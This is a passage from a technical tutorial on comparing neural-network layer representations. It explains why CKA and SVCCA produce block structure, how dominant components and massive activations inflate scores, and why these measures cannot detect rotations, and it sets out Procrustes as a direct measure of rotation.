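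Layers can have high similarity scores without forming a block. If adjacent layers score 0.96 and similarity decays smoothly, layers up to five apart still score above 0.8. On a coarse color scale, this produces a bright band along the diagonal that is easy to mistake for a row of blocks. The length of the difference between successive rows is a better way to detect blocks, because it stays nearly constant under smooth decay and peaks at the edge of a block. *Surfing the Activation Wave* uses these peaks to vary the layers it selects for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a large one to check.

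### Wide and deep image networks

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) introduced the term "block structure" in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* They trained ResNets of 32 to 164 layers, and shallower ones up to ten times the standard width, on the small labelled photographs of CIFAR-10. The small networks showed only the grid pattern that comes from sampling representations both inside and after the residual units. In the larger networks, a long stretch of later layers formed a block with almost identical representations under CKA. The block also appeared in networks without skip connections, so adding outputs to a running sum can't fully explain it. When they retrained a deep network and a wide one from different random starting weights, every run had a block, although its exact size and position varied.

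To test whether a network's absolute size determined if the block appeared, Nguyen and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and reduced the training set. Narrow networks that had no block when trained on the full data developed one when trained on less. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, the block appeared only in deeper networks. Its appearance therefore depended on the network's capacity relative to its task and training data.

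Inside the block, the first principal component of the activations explained most of the variance, and it was nearly the same in every layer. Removing this component before calculating CKA made the block almost disappear. In networks without a block, the first component explained much less of the variance, and its similarity across layers didn't resemble the CKA matrix.

They also tested whether layers in the block contributed to the result. A linear classifier trained on each layer became steadily more accurate with depth in networks without a block, but hardly improved inside a block. They then deleted residual units one by one, starting from the end of each stage (a group of layers that work at the same image resolution) and leaving the skip connections in place. Deleting units from the middle stage had little effect on test accuracy in networks with a block, but reduced it more in networks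 without one.

Each layer in the block still applied a nonlinear function to its input. Its ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, switched on and off about as often as those outside the block.

### How one component produces a score of 0.99

Suppose two layers share one component that holds half of each layer's variance. The other half is spread evenly over 100 directions, and in these the two layers are unrelated. In the variance-weighted formula for CKA, the shared component contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the numerator, and the unrelated directions contribute nothing. The denominator is 0.5² + 100 × 0.005² = 0.2525, so

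CKA = 0.25 / 0.2525 = 0.99

Half the variance is unrelated between the two layers, but this barely lowers the CKA score, because that half is spread over many directions and each one's small share becomes negligible when squared. SVCCA gives only 0.01, because it averages one correlation of 1 with about a hundred correlations of 0.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, compare CKA with angular Procrustes, which rotates one data set as closely as possible onto the other and measures the angle that remains. The cosine of that angle is called the normalized Bures similarity (NBS). They calculate what happens when noise of equal variance replaces component k of a data set:

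CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σᵢλᵢ² and NBS ≈ 1 − λₖ / Σᵢλᵢ

The loss in CKA depends on the square of the component's variance, while the loss in NBS depends on the variance itself. In the example above, replacing the dominant component with noise would lower CKA from 1 to 0.01, and replacing all 100 other directions would lower it only to 0.99. NBS would fall to 0.5 in both cases.

The angular Procrustes score is 1 − 2·arccos(NBS)/π. It drops steeply as soon as NBS falls below 1, which makes it more sensitive than NBS to small components. The table extends the example to other sizes of the shared component, with the remaining variance spread over 100 unrelated directions.

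| Variance in the shared component | CKA | NBS | Angular Procrustes score | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

Cloos and colleagues confirmed their formulas on five sets of recordings from monkey brains. They also adjusted random noise step by step to raise its similarity to a recording. Under CKA, the score was already high before the adjusted data matched the smaller components of the recording, whereas under angular Procrustes these components emerged at much lower scores. For the recording on which they tested the relationship between the two scores, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse.

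A dominant component can also make two layers look different even when the second keeps all the information in the first. Suppose a layer's variance is spread evenly over 100 directions, and the next layer keeps all of them but adds one new component with as much variance as the other 100 combined. CKA between the two layers is then 0.10, although CCA is still 1. Later layers that keep the new component have a CKA close to 1 with each other. If a layer near the output removes it, the matrix has a block with two sharp edges, even though the other 100 directions never changed.

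### The examples behind the component

In the 2020 results, layers outside the block were fairly similar across training runs, but layers inside it were unique to each run. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced this to a small number of images, which they called dominant datapoints. They projected every test image onto the first principal component of layers in the block. Most projections were small, but a few were orders of magnitude larger than the median, and the same images had these large projections in all the layers they compared within a block. The dominant datapoints had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer ResNet and white backgrounds in another run of the same architecture.

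A few examples can account for much of the variance. If 1% of the examples have vectors that point in the same direction and are ten times as long as the rest, that direction holds half the variance after centering. CKA is 0.99 in this case.

The researchers then left the most dominant images out of the CKA calculation, without changing the networks. Removing the top 10% eliminated the block in all three runs of the 164-layer network, and removing the top 1% was enough in one of them. The linear kernel gave the strongest blocks, but blocks also appeared with the RBF and cosine kernels, and removing the dominant images eliminated those too.

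To check that the background color was responsible, they replaced each dominant image with a solid block of the color of its top left pixel. These plain images produced even larger activations than the originals. The network whose dominant images had blue backgrounds responded strongly to solid blue but not to solid white, and the other network did the reverse. Networks trained on tissue scans had dominant images with other simple features, such as a clear pink background or large dark spots.

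The dominant images also changed during training. In a 110-layer network, some block structure was visible after the first pass through the data, and the matrix looked much the same from pass 20 to pass 300, but the set of dominant images settled only much later. Two checkpoints can therefore have nearly identical heatmaps even when their dominant images differ.

A network doesn't need a block to perform well. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective whenever a layer's first component explained more than 20% of the variance. This removed the block without hurting accuracy, which rose slightly on CIFAR-100. Randomly changing the colors of the training images also weakened the block. All these networks were large for their training sets. The researchers left language models, which learn from much larger and more varied data, to later work.

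### Clusters in fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT

Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) gave an early report of blocks in transformer language models in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*. They fine-tuned three encoders, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA, on twelve language tasks and compared the layers using the classification token. Before fine-tuning, similarity between ALBERT's layers declined gradually with distance. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the layers split into two clusters, roughly the first 10 and the last 14.

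Nearly all the fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT models had two blocks of similar layers, often more distinct in RoBERTa. Phang and colleagues suggest that ALBERT changes less abruptly across layers because its layers share one set of weights. The early layers still resembled those of the untuned model, but the late layers resembled none of the untuned model's layers, so fine-tuning had created the boundary between the blocks. ELECTRA showed at most a faint two-block pattern on a few tasks.

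The researchers also fed an intermediate layer's output straight to the classifier, skipping the layers above. Without its top four layers, and with no further training, RoBERTa scored 95.5 on classifying Yelp reviews, compared with 96.1 for the full model. In ELECTRA, removing almost any number of layers ruined performance.

A dominant component may explain the late cluster. A model that sorts texts into two classes needs only one direction in the classification token to separate them. If fine-tuning makes the difference between the classes account for half the variance in the late layers, those layers will score about 0.99 with each other whatever else they contain. Phang and colleagues didn't test this, but they found that the late layers of two fine-tuning runs resembled each other, unlike the blocks in ResNets. They attribute this to the shared pretrained weights, but two models that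 encode the same labels would also show it.

### Recent matrices for decoder models

Usama and Jung (2026) report CKA results for 13 decoder models with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*. They ran 512 web texts of 128 tokens each through every model and averaged the token vectors within each text. They describe an early group of layers, a large middle group whose layers are highly similar to one another, and a late group.

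Their main statistic is the number of layer pairs with a CKA of at least 0.8. Pairs of non-adjacent layers above this threshold outnumber adjacent ones by a factor of 3.6 to 15.9, depending on the model. Adding up both kinds gives the following shares for five of the models:

| Model | Layers | Pairs at 0.8 or above | All pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 325 | 325 | 100% |
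| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 590 | 630 | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 407 | 496 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 151 | 378 | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 146 | 630 | 23% |

These counts are not evidence of blocks. In Gemma-2-2B every pair passes, so the threshold shows no boundary. In Qwen3-4B, 32 adjacent and 114 non-adjacent pairs pass. If similarity decayed smoothly with distance in a 36-layer model, and layers up to five apart passed, the counts would be 35 and 130, which is almost the same ratio.

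The threshold is also hard to interpret because the study uses the standard estimator of CKA with only 512 rows. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, so two unrelated isotropic layers of that width would score 0.88. Real layers have a much lower chance level, but finding out how much lower would require debiased or shuffled scores.

The grouping of layers in Qwen2.5-7B is more informative because the additive baseline can't produce it. Layers 0 to 2 are in the same group as the last layers, despite the middle layers between them. (The paper gives the late layers as 19–27 in one place and 25–27 in another.) In the baseline, every uncorrelated update moves the stream further from its starting point. Usama and Jung attribute the grouping to the way normalization makes the stream's variance grow with depth. Another possible cause is a large component that appears after the first few layers and disappears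 near the end, which would separate the middle layers from both ends.

*CAST* (2025) finds a similar division, with three groups of layers under RBF-kernel CKA, and concludes that the groups perform fundamentally different operations. The similarity matrix alone can't support that conclusion, because it compares the layers' outputs and not the operations that produced them.

### Massive activations

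Massive activations are a known source of large components in language models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes them as values that can be a thousand to a million times the typical size and that occur at only a few tokens and in only a few dimensions. The affected token is usually the first in the text, and sometimes a delimiter.

Sun and colleagues distinguish massive activations from outlier features, which are dimensions with large values at most tokens. Centering in CKA removes the part of an outlier feature that is the same for every token, but it can't remove a massive activation, where a dimension's value is huge at one token and ordinary at the rest.

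Massive activations also tend to stay the same over many layers. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), they emerge in one layer, and the affected token's vector then stays highly consistent across layers and inputs. A run of layers therefore shares one large component, as in the ResNets.

How much a very long first-token vector affects CKA depends on what each row of the activation matrix represents. If each row is one token, each text has 500 tokens, and the first token's vector is 100 times as long as the others, the direction of that vector accounts for about 95% of the variance. The CKA score then mainly reflects the difference between first tokens and all other tokens.

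If each row is an average over one text, the effect can vanish. In a model that reads from left to right, the first token's vector doesn't depend on later tokens. If every text opens with the same special token, that token's vector is therefore the same in every text and adds only a constant to the averages, which centering removes. If the texts open with different words, the huge vectors differ slightly, and these differences can still be large compared with everything else. If the rows are last-token vectors, the first token isn't in the matrix. Recalculating the matrix without the first token is a quick check.

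In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) intervened in models to test the link between massive activations and dominant components. They measured how evenly the variation in a text's token vectors is spread over directions, using an entropy that is close to zero when one direction dominates. In six models, the entropy fell sharply in the same layers where the first token's vector became huge, typically within the first six layers.

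They also proved that this must happen when the first token's vector is long enough. If its squared length is M, the largest squared singular value of the activation matrix is at least M, so when M is large enough, the other directions account for only a small share of the sum of squared singular values.

When the first layer's feed-forward output in Llama 3 8B was set to zero for the first token only, that token's vector stayed within about twice the length of the others, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Attention sinks, in which attention heads focus on the first token, also disappeared. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations build up in more than one layer, and removing the effect completely required intervening in all of them.

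Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues divide a model's depth into three parts: up to about 20%, from 20% to 85%, and above 85%. Massive activations dominate the middle part. In the last part, the other tokens' vectors grow, and the first token's vector goes from over 1,000 times as long as theirs to less than 10 times as long. These boundaries roughly match the groups in Qwen2.5-7B, where the early and late layers resemble each other more than they resemble the middle layers. But the study used uncentered activations and didn't calculate CKA. It shows that massive activations cause the dominant component, but not whether removing them would also remove a block in the CKA matrix.

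The token-rescaling results of Gahtan and colleagues, described in the previous section, come closer to a direct test. Average CKA rose in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-27B, as one would expect if oversized tokens had separated some layers from the rest. But an average can't show whether the edges of a block faded. Checking that would require comparing the full matrices before and after rescaling, or before and after the intervention in Llama 3 8B.

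### Telling the causes apart

*A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* (2026) uses "phase" for a theoretical stage of computation and "block" for a run of layers that a measure such as cosine similarity groups together, two ideas that often go by the same name. A block may reflect a real stage, but it may also come from a dominant component or from small updates.

Small updates can produce blocks in the additive baseline. In a 12-layer example, each update has 1% of the stream's variance, except the seventh, which has as much variance as the stream. CKA is at least 0.95 among the first six layers and among the last six, but at most 0.5 between the two groups. The matrix has two clear blocks, although no component dominates and no two layers need to do the same thing.

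Three checks separate the causes:

| Cause of the block | Removing the first component, or the rows that dominate it | Size of the updates | Replacing a layer with another from the same block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant component | The block fades | Can be large or small | Result can go either way |
| Small updates | The block remains | Small inside the block, large at its edge | Little effect, but deleting the layer also has little effect |
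| Real stage of processing | The block remains | Can be large or small | Little effect, although deleting the layer does harm |

The effect of replacing a layer with another from the same block needs to be compared with the effect of deleting it. If a layer adds almost nothing, nearly any similarly small replacement will do little harm, so a harmless exchange is not evidence that the two layers perform the same operation. Replacing the layer with one from a different block is a further control.

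The causes can also occur together, because a dominant component can itself be part of a real stage of processing. In Llama 3 8B, removing the dominant component from the running model also made the attention sinks vanish, which shows that the model was using that component. Removing a component only from the recorded activations shows where the CKA score came from, but not whether the model uses the component.

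The best evidence that these blocks are real stages comes from vision transformers. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (2025), Jacobs, Fel and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare each token's vectors across layers and found blocks in a wide range of models. They set the block boundaries with an algorithm that maximized similarity within blocks and minimized it between them. In DINOv2-B, an image model trained without labels, swapping layers within a block preserved accuracy, but using a layer from another block made the model collapse.

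They then trained simplified models, in which each block was a single layer applied repeatedly, to reproduce the original model's activations at every depth and its final output. With two repeated layers, the simplified model reached 96% of DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet, measured with a linear classifier, and with three it reached 98%. In smaller tests on CIFAR-100, block boundaries based on the similarity matrix often gave better results than random ones. Because the simplified models learned new weights, these results show that a single layer applied repeatedly can be trained to replace a block, but they don't show that the original layers were interchangeable.

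In TabPFN-3, a transformer for tabular data, layers with very similar outputs were not interchangeable. *When Does Depth Help?* examined the model's 24 layers on 272 data sets and found a clear block in the middle under both CKA and cosine similarity. Representations changed least from layer to layer inside this block, which suggests small updates. Many components were needed to explain 90% of the variance there, which makes a single dominant component less likely. Yet repeating one layer or changing the order of the layers made predictions worse on average.

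A test of whether a run of layers has a function of its own also needs a comparison with equally long runs elsewhere. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* includes such a comparison. It used CKA on activations from inside the layers, not from the residual stream, to find the layers whose relation to the rest of the model had changed most during reasoning training. These layers were not blocks in the sense used here. Copying their weights into a matching model without that training raised accuracy on three sets of math problems by an average of 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points. Copying an equally long run from elsewhere lowered accuracy on average if the run didn't overlap the selected one.

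## Why CKA and SVCCA cannot detect a rotation

Rotating all of a layer's vectors by the same orthogonal matrix R turns the activation matrix X into XR. One line of algebra for each measure shows that the score stays the same:

CKA: (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

SVCCA: XR = USVᵀR = US(RᵀV)ᵀ

Rotating a layer's activations X by a rotation matrix R gives XR, whose Gram matrix is XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ because RRᵀ is the identity. CKA depends only on the Gram matrix, so it doesn't change. SVCCA uses the singular value decomposition X = USVᵀ. The rotation changes the principal components from V to RᵀV but leaves U and S the same. SVCCA uses S to decide how many components to keep and U to calculate the correlations, so its result doesn't change either. Centering makes no difference, because the mean rotates with the data.

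A larger sample or a different estimator doesn't make a rotation detectable. The debiased estimator uses the same Gram matrix and the RBF kernel depends only on distances, both of which a rotation preserves. CKA(XR, YQ) equals CKA(X, Y) for any two rotations R and Q, so even rotating the two layers independently doesn't change the score.

### The four points after a quarter turn

| Token | First layer | After a 90° turn | Cosine between the two |
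|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 0 |
| b | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | 0 |
| c | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | 0 |
| d | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | 0 |

The rotation turns every point by 90 degrees, yet CKA and SVCCA are both 1. The dot products of a with the four points are 5, 3, −3 and −5 in both layers. In the column form of CKA, the rotation moves the nonzero entries of YᵀX off the diagonal, where they are 16 and −4. CKA sums the squares of the entries, so it doesn't matter which column of one layer matches which column of the other. By contrast, the fourfold stretch from the earlier sections lowers CKA to 0.47, while the cosine between each point's old and new positions is still 0.8.

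*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) makes the same comparison with real activations. It rotates the activations of layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which have 896 dimensions, in steps from their original position to a random rotation. The cosines below are derived from the distances, assuming that the full rotation leaves the vectors perpendicular to the originals on average, as expected in so many dimensions.

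| Fraction of the full rotation | Mean squared distance from the original | Approximate cosine | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 11,000 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 69,000 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 250,000 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 490,000 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 700,000 | 0 | 0 |

A rotation can also change how a layer's information is spread over its columns. *Geometric Stability* (2026) measures this by splitting the columns at random into two halves and comparing how similarly the halves arrange the examples. Rotating one representation so that its columns became its principal components lowered this score from 0.903 to nearly zero, while CKA stayed at 1.000.

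### Common and relative rotation

CKA does change when the directions in a layer rotate relative to one another. Suppose a layer represents two features, such as whether a noun is plural and whether it names an animal, along two directions 90° apart. The features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the next layer rotates both directions together, they stay 90° apart and the CKA between the two layers is 1. If the next layer represents the features at any other angle to each other, CKA falls below 1.

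Let f and g be the columns of feature values, each scaled to length 1. The Gram matrix of the original layer is ffᵀ + ggᵀ, and the next layer's has the extra term cos θ (fgᵀ + gfᵀ). The numerator of CKA is 2, and the two norms are √2 and √(2 + 2cos²θ), so

CKA = 1 / √(1 + cos²θ)

At 60° this is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. The effect is much smaller if one feature has little variance.

| Angle between the features in the next layer | CKA, equal variances | CKA, one feature with 1% of the other's variance |
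|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.89 | 0.998 |
| 30° | 0.76 | 0.993 |
| 0° | 0.71 | 0.990 |

CKA therefore measures changes in the angles between features, weighted by variance. With equal variances, SVCCA is 1 at every angle in the table. At 0°, the features have merged and no linear readout can separate them, but SVCCA is still 1 because it divides by the smaller number of components, which is then 1.

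A relative rotation changes the angle between two directions, which stretches the space. Any invertible linear map consists of a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. Moving two directions from 90° to 60° apart stretches the space by a factor of 1.22 along the line midway between them and shrinks it to 0.71 of its size perpendicular to that line. CKA is sensitive to the stretch but not to any rotation that comes with it.

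### What the scores allow one to conclude

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Low CKA | The change is not a pure rotation with uniform scaling | A rotation combined with a stretch or with new content |
| High CKA | The large components keep their arrangement | A rotation of any size, and changes in small components |
| High SVCCA, low CKA | Probably a stretch | A large new component, or too few rows for SVCCA |
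| High CKA, low cosine | Probably a rotation or a shift of the mean | Which of the two it is, until one centers the vectors |
| High CKA, high cosine after centering | The large components have barely turned | Turns in small components or single features |

The firmest conclusion comes from a low CKA score, which rules out a pure rotation with uniform scaling because that would give exactly 1 in any sample. The other conclusions depend on the chance level and on whether one component dominates, as it does in some of the blocks described in the previous section.

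The mean needs separate treatment because it affects the usual cosine but not CKA. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) points out that centering makes CKA insensitive to translation. For example, adding (0, 10) to each of the four points leaves CKA at 1 but lowers the mean cosine between old and new vectors to 0.18. Centering the vectors returns the cosine to 1, which shows that the change was a shift. After the quarter turn, the cosine is 0 with or without centering.

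A large mean can also hide a rotation from cosine similarity. If all four points have a third coordinate of 20 in both layers, and the first two coordinates make a quarter turn, the ordinary cosine is 0.99 but the centered cosine is 0. Researchers who use cosine similarity to look for rotation should center each layer first, even when the uncentered score is high. Computing the centered cosine would also help explain the results for OLMo-2-7B, where the average cosine was well below the average CKA.

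### One rotation for the whole residual stream

A common argument for ignoring rotations is that a model's coordinates are arbitrary. In a transformer, this is true of one rotation applied to the entire residual stream. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument and presents a training method that uses this symmetry.

Let x be a token's vector, written as a row, and N the normalization before a sublayer. The matrix W_in reads from the stream, and W_out writes the sublayer's internal result z back to it. Now replace x with xR, W_in with RᵀW_in and W_out with W_outR:

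N(xR)RᵀW_in = N(x)RRᵀW_in = N(x)W_in

xR + zW_outR = (x + zW_out)R

The sublayer receives the same input as before the rotation and adds its output to the residual stream in the rotated coordinates. Rotating the embeddings and the final readout in the same way leaves every prediction unchanged.

The derivation requires N(xR) = N(x)R, so the symmetry depends on the type of normalization. RMSNorm meets this condition because it divides a vector by a multiple of its length, which a rotation doesn't change. In practice, RMSNorm also multiplies each column by a learned factor, called a gain, and unequal gains break the symmetry. If the normalization comes before the sublayer, multiplying the gains into W_in restores the symmetry. *ConQuR* (2026), a method for storing activations with fewer bits, does this and then builds a rotation into the weights without altering the model's full-precision output.

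Some models normalize a sublayer's output just before adding it to the stream. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that unequal gains at that point break the symmetry, because they sit between W_out and the stream. LayerNorm, an older design, restricts the symmetry further because it subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Only rotations that keep or reverse this direction leave the model unchanged, unless one first builds the subtraction into the weights.

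Gong and colleagues measured how much these conditions matter in a randomly initialized transformer with about a million parameters. With RMSNorm and one shared rotation, the predictions hardly changed. With LayerNorm the change was very small, but this result may understate the effect in trained models, because gains normally start equal and become unequal during training. Giving each weight matrix its own random rotation changed the predictions significantly.

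### Why a turn between two layers is different

The symmetry requires the same rotation R at every depth, because each sublayer adds its output to the residual stream. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* notes that using different rotations at successive layers would require an extra matrix on the residual path, which an ordinary transformer doesn't have.

A 12-layer transformer can be rotated freely only if every layer gets the same rotation, but CKA and SVCCA also ignore rotations that differ between layers. Cosine similarity is more suitable because it stays the same when the whole model is rotated. Such a rotation R turns x and y, a token's vectors at two layers, into xR and yR, without changing their lengths or dot product. If the cosine between two layers is low, no rotation of the whole model will raise it.

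A transformer can rotate the residual stream only by adding updates to it. Rotating a vector by an angle θ without changing its length takes an update 2 sin(θ/2) times as long as the vector. Two layers can therefore have a CKA of 1 even when they differ by a 90° rotation, which takes an update about 1.41 times as long as the original vector.

Han points out that rotating a representation generally changes the model's output if the later weights that use it stay the same. Han also trained a corrupted language model's internal representations to resemble the original model's, until CKA was about 0.99 in each layer. The corrupted model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was still 100 to 10,000 times the original's. Training it to match the original's output probabilities brought perplexity to within about 1% of the original's, although CKA was no higher than before.

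Han argues that the failure comes from the invariance, because training for high CKA doesn't put the information in the coordinates that later weights use. Another possible explanation is that the lost information was in small components, which have little effect on CKA. Han rejects this explanation because another loss based on Gram matrices is equally insensitive to rotation. But that loss may also give small components little weight, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right. A better test would be to rotate the repaired activations back towards the original coordinates before passing them to later layers.

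Directions matter most clearly in the final readout, which assigns one fixed direction to each token in the vocabulary and scores the token by how far the final vector extends along it. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) tested five 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 by rotating their attention values, the vectors that attention averages across tokens, either towards these readout directions or randomly. Rotating the values towards the readout directions raised the next-token loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size at 10°, and 84 times as much at 20°.

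At 40° the ratio fell to 16, because a rotation that large does damage in any direction. When each token kept its own rotated value instead of an average over tokens, the ratio was close to 1, so the averaging caused the harm. The experiment rotated attention values and did not test a rotation between two layers of the residual stream, but it shows that rotations of equal size can have very different effects.

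### What a whole-layer score leaves out about one feature

Suppose a layer has 50 uncorrelated features of equal variance, all at right angles to each other. In the next layer, one of them turns by 90° into a direction that no other feature uses, while the other 49 stay the same. All the angles between features are still 90°, so CKA is exactly 1. The average cosine between each token's vectors at the two layers is about 0.98. But a readout trained to detect the rotated feature at the earlier layer cannot detect it at the later one.

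In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026), Järve, Khajuria and colleagues compared CKA with the histories of individual features. They trained a small 12-layer vision transformer for 300 passes through ImageNet. At many points in training, they fitted a sparse autoencoder to each layer's classification token. This small network rebuilds each vector from a few of its 960 learned features. They then recorded how strongly each feature responded to each test image.

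To look for a feature at another layer or training stage, they used two methods and kept the higher score. The first method was to apply the original autoencoder unchanged. A low score from this method could mean that the feature had disappeared or that it had only rotated. The second method was to train a new autoencoder at that layer or stage and look for the feature whose responses to the images matched best. This can find a rotated feature, but only if both autoencoders have learned it.

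Starting from layer 8 after one pass through the data, CKA showed a general trend over layers and training time, but individual features from the same starting point followed varied patterns that the CKA map didn't show. Across the whole study, some features stayed near one layer, some spread over many, and others moved, mostly towards earlier layers and early in training. The study covers one small architecture with one autoencoder per location, so these exact proportions may not carry over to other models, but the mismatch between the whole-layer trend and individual features doesn't depend on them.

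Concept directions in other models also change considerably with depth. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) followed 17 types of concept in 29 architectures (493 combinations). For each combination, it compared the concept's direction at the start and end of the run of layers where the concept forms. The average cosine was 0.285, an angle of about 73°, and 91.5% were below 0.5. Errors in estimating the directions would lower the measured cosines somewhat. Even so, a high CKA score between two layers is no reason to expect a direction found at one to work at the other.

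### Why comparisons between models need the invariance

Insensitivity to rotation is an advantage when comparing separately trained models. Kornblith and colleagues argue that if the distribution of initial weights favors no direction, gradient descent is as likely to produce a network as any rotated version of it. The argument is less exact for transformers, because the usual optimizer, Adam, adjusts each coordinate separately, and trained models develop special axes. But the special axes can still differ between runs, and reordering axes is a rotation in the sense used here.

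In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) measured the effect in nine Pythia-70m language models that differ in random seed. At every site from the third layer on, a sparse autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another model's activations worse than predicting their average would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two models, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance, depending on the site.

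McCann also checked whether each autoencoder feature responded to the same tokens in both models. The average correlation rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after the rotation, so rotation accounted for only part of the mismatch. Two layers can agree well overall while their individual features agree only weakly, whether the layers come from the same model or from different ones.

In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) used CKA for a comparison that requires invariance to rotation. They trained 30 small transformers from different random starting points on an artificial language resembling Python code, and tested whether training on part of the grammar first makes the resulting models more alike. In two-layer models, 20 passes of this initial training raised the average CKA between attention layers from 0.249 to 0.303 over all 435 pairs of models. The average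 for feed-forward layers fell slightly, from 0.535 to 0.511. Comparing the models' vectors directly would have mixed any effect of the initial training with the arbitrary rotation between each pair.

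## Measuring rotation between layers directly

CKA and SVCCA ignore rotations, but the layers of one transformer share a coordinate system, so we can measure a rotation between them. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation that brings one layer's activation matrix closest to another's. The size of that rotation shows how far the representation has turned, and the remaining mismatch shows how much of the change rotation doesn't explain.

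### Fitting the best rotation

For centered activation matrices X and Y with the same rows, the method has four steps:

1. Multiply the matrices to get XᵀY, whose entries are proportional to the covariances between the columns of the two layers.
2. Decompose the result as XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values σᵢ.
3. Multiply the outer factors to get the rotation, R = UVᵀ.
4. Split the second layer into a rotated copy of the first and a remainder, Y = XR + E.

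This R is the best choice because of how the remainder depends on it:

‖Y − XR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY)

The rotation R affects only the last term. The trace in that term is largest when R cancels U and V, and it then equals the sum of the singular values.

In the example below, the second layer is the four-point data with the second coordinate multiplied by 4, followed by a quarter turn.

| Token | First layer X | Second layer Y | Rotated copy XR | Remainder E |
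|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | (−4, 2) | (−1, 2) | (−3, 0) |
| b | (2, −1) | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | (3, 0) |
| c | (−2, 1) | (−4, −2) | (−1, −2) | (−3, 0) |
| d | (−2, −1) | (4, −2) | (1, −2) | (3, 0) |

The matrix XᵀY has zeros on the diagonal and 16 and −16 off it, so R is exactly the quarter turn. The remainder contains the stretch.

There are two ways to express how much the rotation explains:

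- The share of the second layer is 1 − ‖E‖²/‖Y‖², here 1 − 36/80 = 0.55.
- The share of the change is 1 − ‖E‖²/‖Y − X‖², here 1 − 36/100 = 0.64.

Only the share of the change depends on the quarter turn. Without the turn, R would be the identity and the remainder would be just as large. The share of the second layer would still be 0.55, but the share of the change would be 0. A paper therefore needs to state which share it reports and how large the rotation R is.

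A rotation preserves length, so it fits less well when activations grow between layers. If Y were X multiplied by 1.74, the rotation would explain 82% of Y. Some versions of the method also fit a scaling factor.

Relative displacement, ‖y − x‖/‖x‖, is a simpler measure. It divides the length of a token's update by the length of the token's vector before the update. It measures how far a vector moved, but not whether all the vectors turned together.

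*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses Procrustes to align each layer with a target layer before looking for non-linear changes, which it takes to be the steps of deduction. It fits the rotation on part of the training data and applies it to separate validation data, which guards against fitting noise. But the alignment doesn't remove stretches and linear additions, so the remaining changes aren't purely non-linear.

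### What a measured rotation has to beat

Suppose a layer adds an update F that is uncorrelated with the stream, as in the additive baseline. Then XᵀF = 0, so XᵀY = XᵀX. This matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so U = V and R is the identity. Each token's vector can still turn a long way. For example, a perpendicular update 0.55 times as long as the vector turns it by 29°. But different tokens turn in unrelated directions, so they share no common rotation, and a low cosine between two layers is not evidence of one.

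The usual measure of a rotation's size is its distance from the identity, ‖R − I‖ = √(2d − 2 tr R). If every direction turns by the same angle θ, the distance is √(2d(1 − cos θ)). For a random rotation, the trace is close to zero, so the distance is about √(2d). The table gives values for width d = 768.

| Rotation | Distance from the identity |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 10° in every direction | 4.8 |
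| 29° in every direction | 13.9 |
| 60° in every direction | 27.7 |
| 90° in every direction | 39.2 |
| Random | about 39.2 |

Small samples make R closer to a random rotation. With n rows, XᵀY has rank at most n − 1 after centering. If d is larger than that, the data don't determine R in the remaining dimensions, and the software fills them in arbitrarily. With 500 rows and 768 dimensions, even two identical layers could have a measured distance of about 23, as large as that from a real 50° rotation in every direction.

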